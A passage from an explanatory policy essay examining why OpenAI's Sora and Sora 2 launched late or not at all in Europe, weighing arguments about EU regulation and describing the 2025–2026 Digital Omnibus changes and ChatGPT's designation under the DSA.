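By 30 October, OpenAI had expanded the app to Japan, South Korea, Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. Gizmodo's *Can You Access Sora 2 Outside the US and Canada in 2026?* reports that it had not reached Europe, the UK, Australia or India by the time OpenAI closed it on 26 April 2026. Europeans therefore never got the app, which Americans had been able to use for 208 days.

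European law cannot explain why Sora 2 did not launch in Australia or India at first. OpenAI released it by invitation in a few countries, which suggests that the company was limiting the number of users, perhaps to save computing power. By contrast, OpenAI held back the original Sora only in Europe, so that delay needs an explanation specific to Europe.

OpenAI also did little to keep Europeans out of Sora 2. A German user with an American App Store account and an invitation could install and use the app without a VPN, according to heise online's *Video generator Sora*. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, however, because EU law mainly covers services that companies offer to people in the EU, not ones that a few people reach through a workaround.

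European developers probably had official access to Sora 2 while OpenAI held back the consumer product. TechInformed reported that OpenAI added Sora 2 to its API on 6 October 2025, and OpenAI lists EU members such as Austria and Belgium among the countries where it supports the API. Claude 3 Opus had also been open to European developers while consumers waited for the web version.

European law may still have played some part in the app's absence. Sora 2 let people share videos and appear in them, which raised the same questions about moderation and personal data as the original Sora, and OpenAI later expanded it to Asia rather than Europe. But Sora and Sora 2 would both appear in a comparison of only the United States and Europe as American products that Europeans did not get at launch. Adding countries such as Australia, India and Brazil to GovAI's comparison would help to separate delays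 specific to Europe from gradual launches.

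## Are the delays worth their cost?

Nobody has measured what Europeans lost or gained by waiting 81 days for Sora. The loss was probably small, but there is no public evidence that the wait made the product safer. Critics of European regulation say unclear and overlapping rules keep useful tools away from people and businesses. Defenders say checking products first is worth a delay of a few months. Since the launch, the EU has postponed part of the AI Act and started to revise the GDPR, but it has not relaxed the content moderation rules that OpenAI cited in December 2024.

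### The critics' case

In January 2025, while Sora was still unavailable in Europe, the Fortune article *Innovation Gap* (Burke, 2025) called Sora the "latest casualty" of European regulation. Burke warned that European companies without the newest AI tools would fall behind competitors in America and Asia, and that investors and skilled workers would go elsewhere. Rich Pleeth, who runs the logistics company Fin, compared Europeans to pupils who may watch the science experiments but not take part. Burke's warnings are predictions, and the article does not estimate what any delay has cost. It also mentions online guides to getting around the restrictions on Sora, which suggest that some Europeans wanted to use it but do not show how many.

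The claim that delays hold back productivity is plausible but hard to test. In a policy paper for the EU, OpenAI (2026) cites a European Investment Bank study that found AI was already raising labour productivity in Europe by around 4%. That figure covers AI in general, and Europe made the gain under its existing rules. The harm from a delay depends on how much better the late product is than the tools people already have. For language models, the difference may usually have been small, since GovAI found only one period when the EU lacked full access to the top-ranked model. Nobody seems to have compared video generators in this way.

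Google has used broader statistics to make the same case. According to TechRepublic, a Google report found that Europe filed 2% of the world's AI patents in 2022, against 61% for China and 21% for the United States. Google blamed much of this gap on regulation, and complained that the EU had introduced over 100 pieces of digital legislation since 2019. But in 2022 the AI Act was not yet law, and companies did not have to comply with the DMA or most of the DSA. The GDPR could have contributed to the gap, as could many things unrelated to regulation, such as investment.

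*Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, an open letter that Meta drafted in September 2024, made a more precise complaint. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed it, along with the heads of European companies such as Ericsson, SAP and Spotify, several start-up founders and some academic researchers. They wrote that data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use to train AI models. They argued that without a change, Europe would miss out on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and on the latest multimodal models.

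The signatories wanted regulators to interpret the GDPR in a modern way and to make "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions". They did not ask the EU to abolish it. Meta had an obvious interest in this because the Irish regulator had asked it to pause its own training plans three months before the letter. Meta was also the only big AI developer to sign. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not. The letter is therefore poor evidence of OpenAI's views, and it predates the Sora launch by almost three months.

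### The defenders' case

Jourová, the European commissioner who suggested that Europe might get new technology up to half a year late, told CEPA that nobody was stopping "Google and others" from introducing it. She said the EU wanted "to be sure" that innovations would do people good, though her comments were not about Sora.

Consumer and privacy groups dispute that a delay is a loss. Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC argued that if companies cannot guarantee that their AI products respect the law, "consumers are not missing out", because those products are not yet safe enough for the EU market. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, said that people do not expect companies to train AI on their public posts, and that data protection is a fundamental right that developers should consider from the design stage.

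TechRepublic cites the social network X as an example of what regulators can achieve. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, after the Irish Data Protection Commission took it to court. But the regulator won that change through a lawsuit, so it does not show that delaying a launch protects people. The Irish regulator's review of ChatGPT Agent is a better example, because it led to clearer information for users before the product reached the EU. No regulator has described a similar improvement to Sora.

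Pant's argument works best where a product would have broken the law. It is weaker where a company cannot tell what the law requires, because the company may hold back a lawful product, and Europeans would then wait without getting any extra protection. Regulators could shorten such delays by giving clearer or faster guidance, without lowering any standard.

GovAI's comparison with the UK, which had fewer delays under very similar law, somewhat supports this. But GovAI did not examine whether the extra delays better protected people in the EU. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays as one factor when they design and implement AI rules.

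### Subscribers and European developers

When Sora reached the EU, Techzine concluded that two months without it "seem surmountable". The wait was closer to three months, about a sixth of the time between Sora's launch and the closure of its website and apps. Most European subscribers probably still lost little, because they had the rest of their ChatGPT subscription and few people would have depended on Sora's short clips. Film-makers and advertising agencies competing with Americans may have lost more, but nobody has surveyed them about it.

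Techzine was more concerned about European developers. OpenAI could launch Sora in the United States, earn money from it and learn from its users while preparing for Europe. A European company building a rival would have to comply with European law before it could launch at home.

Such a company could try launching in America first, which would let it put off most of its work on the DSA and the AI Act, but a company established in the EU would still have to comply with the GDPR from the start. Anu Jain, who runs the AI data company Nexus Cognitive, told Burke that Europe's data requirements cause difficulties long before a company has a product to release. Jain's company sells help with preparing data for AI, so it benefits when that work is complicated.

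Strict rules at home can also have advantages. A company that designs its product around the GDPR from the start does not have to rebuild it later, and small firms have lighter duties under the DSA. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that competitiveness requires good regulation, because businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. The open letter's signatories asked for something similar, although Berjon objects to many of the changes the European Commission has since proposed.

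The burden on European developers could matter more than the delays, but it is harder to measure. GovAI could count delayed American models because they had already launched in the United States, but no such count would include a European video generator that nobody built because of the compliance costs.

### Do companies delay launches to put pressure on lawmakers?

Many European policymakers believe that American companies hold back products to undermine the new rules, according to CEPA, which does not name the policymakers. The companies told CEPA that they were only being prudent. Bill Echikson, a senior fellow at CEPA's Digital Innovation Initiative, told Burke that companies were delaying launches because of uncertainty, especially about fines, but might also be "making a political point about overregulation".

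Waiting is an expensive way to make that point, because it keeps the company out of a market of about 448 million people. Launching too early can also be expensive, because the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Altman warned in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe, then took the warning back within days. It was more conditional than the headlines suggested, though it is often cited as evidence that OpenAI uses access to Europe as a bargaining tool. According to *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023), he was worried that the draft AI Act might classify models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring additional safety requirements. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He also called the law "not inherently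 flawed".

In July 2025, OpenAI moved closer to the EU's rules. Early that month, some companies and several member states were asking for a pause in the AI Act, but the European Commission refused. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI models if the member states' representatives on the EU's AI Board approved it. In the same announcement, it complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and set out plans to invest in data centres and work with European governments.

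This makes it unlikely that OpenAI was preparing to leave, but it does not show whether Altman was bluffing in 2023. By 2025 the law differed from the draft he had criticised and did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. Altman may have dropped his warning because the problem had gone away, or his warning may have helped remove it. The code is also voluntary, and OpenAI would have had the underlying duties anyway.

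Internal documents would be the best evidence of deliberate pressure, such as a message telling staff to hold back a finished, legally cleared product until after a vote. Without them, outsiders can look at what changed before the launch. Pressure is the more likely explanation if a company releases an unaltered product as soon as lawmakers give way, and caution is more likely if the product has new safeguards or a regulator confirms that it asked for changes. Sora fits neither pattern clearly, since nobody has identified a concession from lawmakers or a change to the product.

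Siri AI is a clearer case of bargaining, because Apple publicly named its terms for launching. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, responded in June 2026 that not launching was Apple's "own decision" and that "nothing" in the DMA blocked the company from bringing new products to market, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Apple's refusal to launch puts pressure on the Commission even if the company believes its security argument.

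The Commission and members of the European Parliament do not seem to have made a comparable public response to Sora. UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a plan in January 2025 to make the country an "AI maker" rather than an "AI taker", while British subscribers were still waiting for Sora. Burke discusses the plan alongside the delays but quotes no government reaction to them.

### What lawmakers changed

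Four months after refusing a pause, the Commission softened its position. Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) quotes Regnier saying the Commission was "hearing concerns from the industry and from our member states". He did not mention Sora, and there is no public evidence that its delay influenced what followed.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act and data rules. The part on the AI Act became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

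The EU's AI Omnibus mainly postponed the duties on high-risk systems. For uses such as screening job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts. Neither postponement would have helped Sora, which was not a high-risk system.

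The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. These bans matter more for video generators. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Critics faulted the postponement both for loosening regulation and for changing too little. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called the proposal a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and warned that biased AI could cost people loans, Davies reported. *The EU’s AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) had already argued that a turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a rule-maker. By contrast, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act is too demanding and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real",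 since the EU had mostly bought itself time.

The omnibus did not cancel the duties to disclose AI-generated content. According to the law firm Cobalt, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission has published guidelines on them. There is also a voluntary code on marking such content.

### The unfinished data rules

The second part of the package, which is not yet law, is closer to the problem GovAI identified because it would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

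The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that some information that could identify a person would no longer always count. The Council rejected this, as the EU's data protection authorities had urged. But it supported letting companies use some sensitive data for AI training under new safeguards, and it wants to clarify the legal grounds for training on personal data in general.

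Clearer grounds for training would answer part of the open letter's complaint and could also help companies that train on their users' content by default, as OpenAI did with Sora. Privacy campaigners think Europeans would give up too much. After the leak of a draft by the Irish government, which was chairing the Council, noyb, in *KI*, called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies.

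### Would the changes have helped Sora?

The Digital Omnibus does not loosen the DSA or the UK's Online Safety Act, the two laws OpenAI most likely had in mind when it answered Hersey in December 2024.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the rules OpenAI named |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties | In force | None |
| AI Act duties to disclose AI-generated content | Apply since 2 August 2026 | None |
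| AI Act bans on generating non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Apply since 2 December 2026 | None directly, though they address some of the same harms |
| GDPR amendments | Proposed, not law | None |
| Stricter DSA duties for ChatGPT | Due to apply by January 2027 | More duties for OpenAI |

The last change goes against the critics' demands. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brought it under the DSA's heaviest duties. OpenAI had reported around 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

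OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, set up an independent compliance function and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also give regulators data on request. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was preparing to comply.

The designation came after Sora had closed, and it covers ChatGPT rather than every OpenAI product. But it could affect when Europeans get new ChatGPT features. Under the DSA, a designated service must assess its risks before it adds a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. If OpenAI built a video generator into ChatGPT, it might have to complete this assessment before offering the generator in the EU. That could delay the EU launch, unless OpenAI finished the assessment before launching elsewhere.
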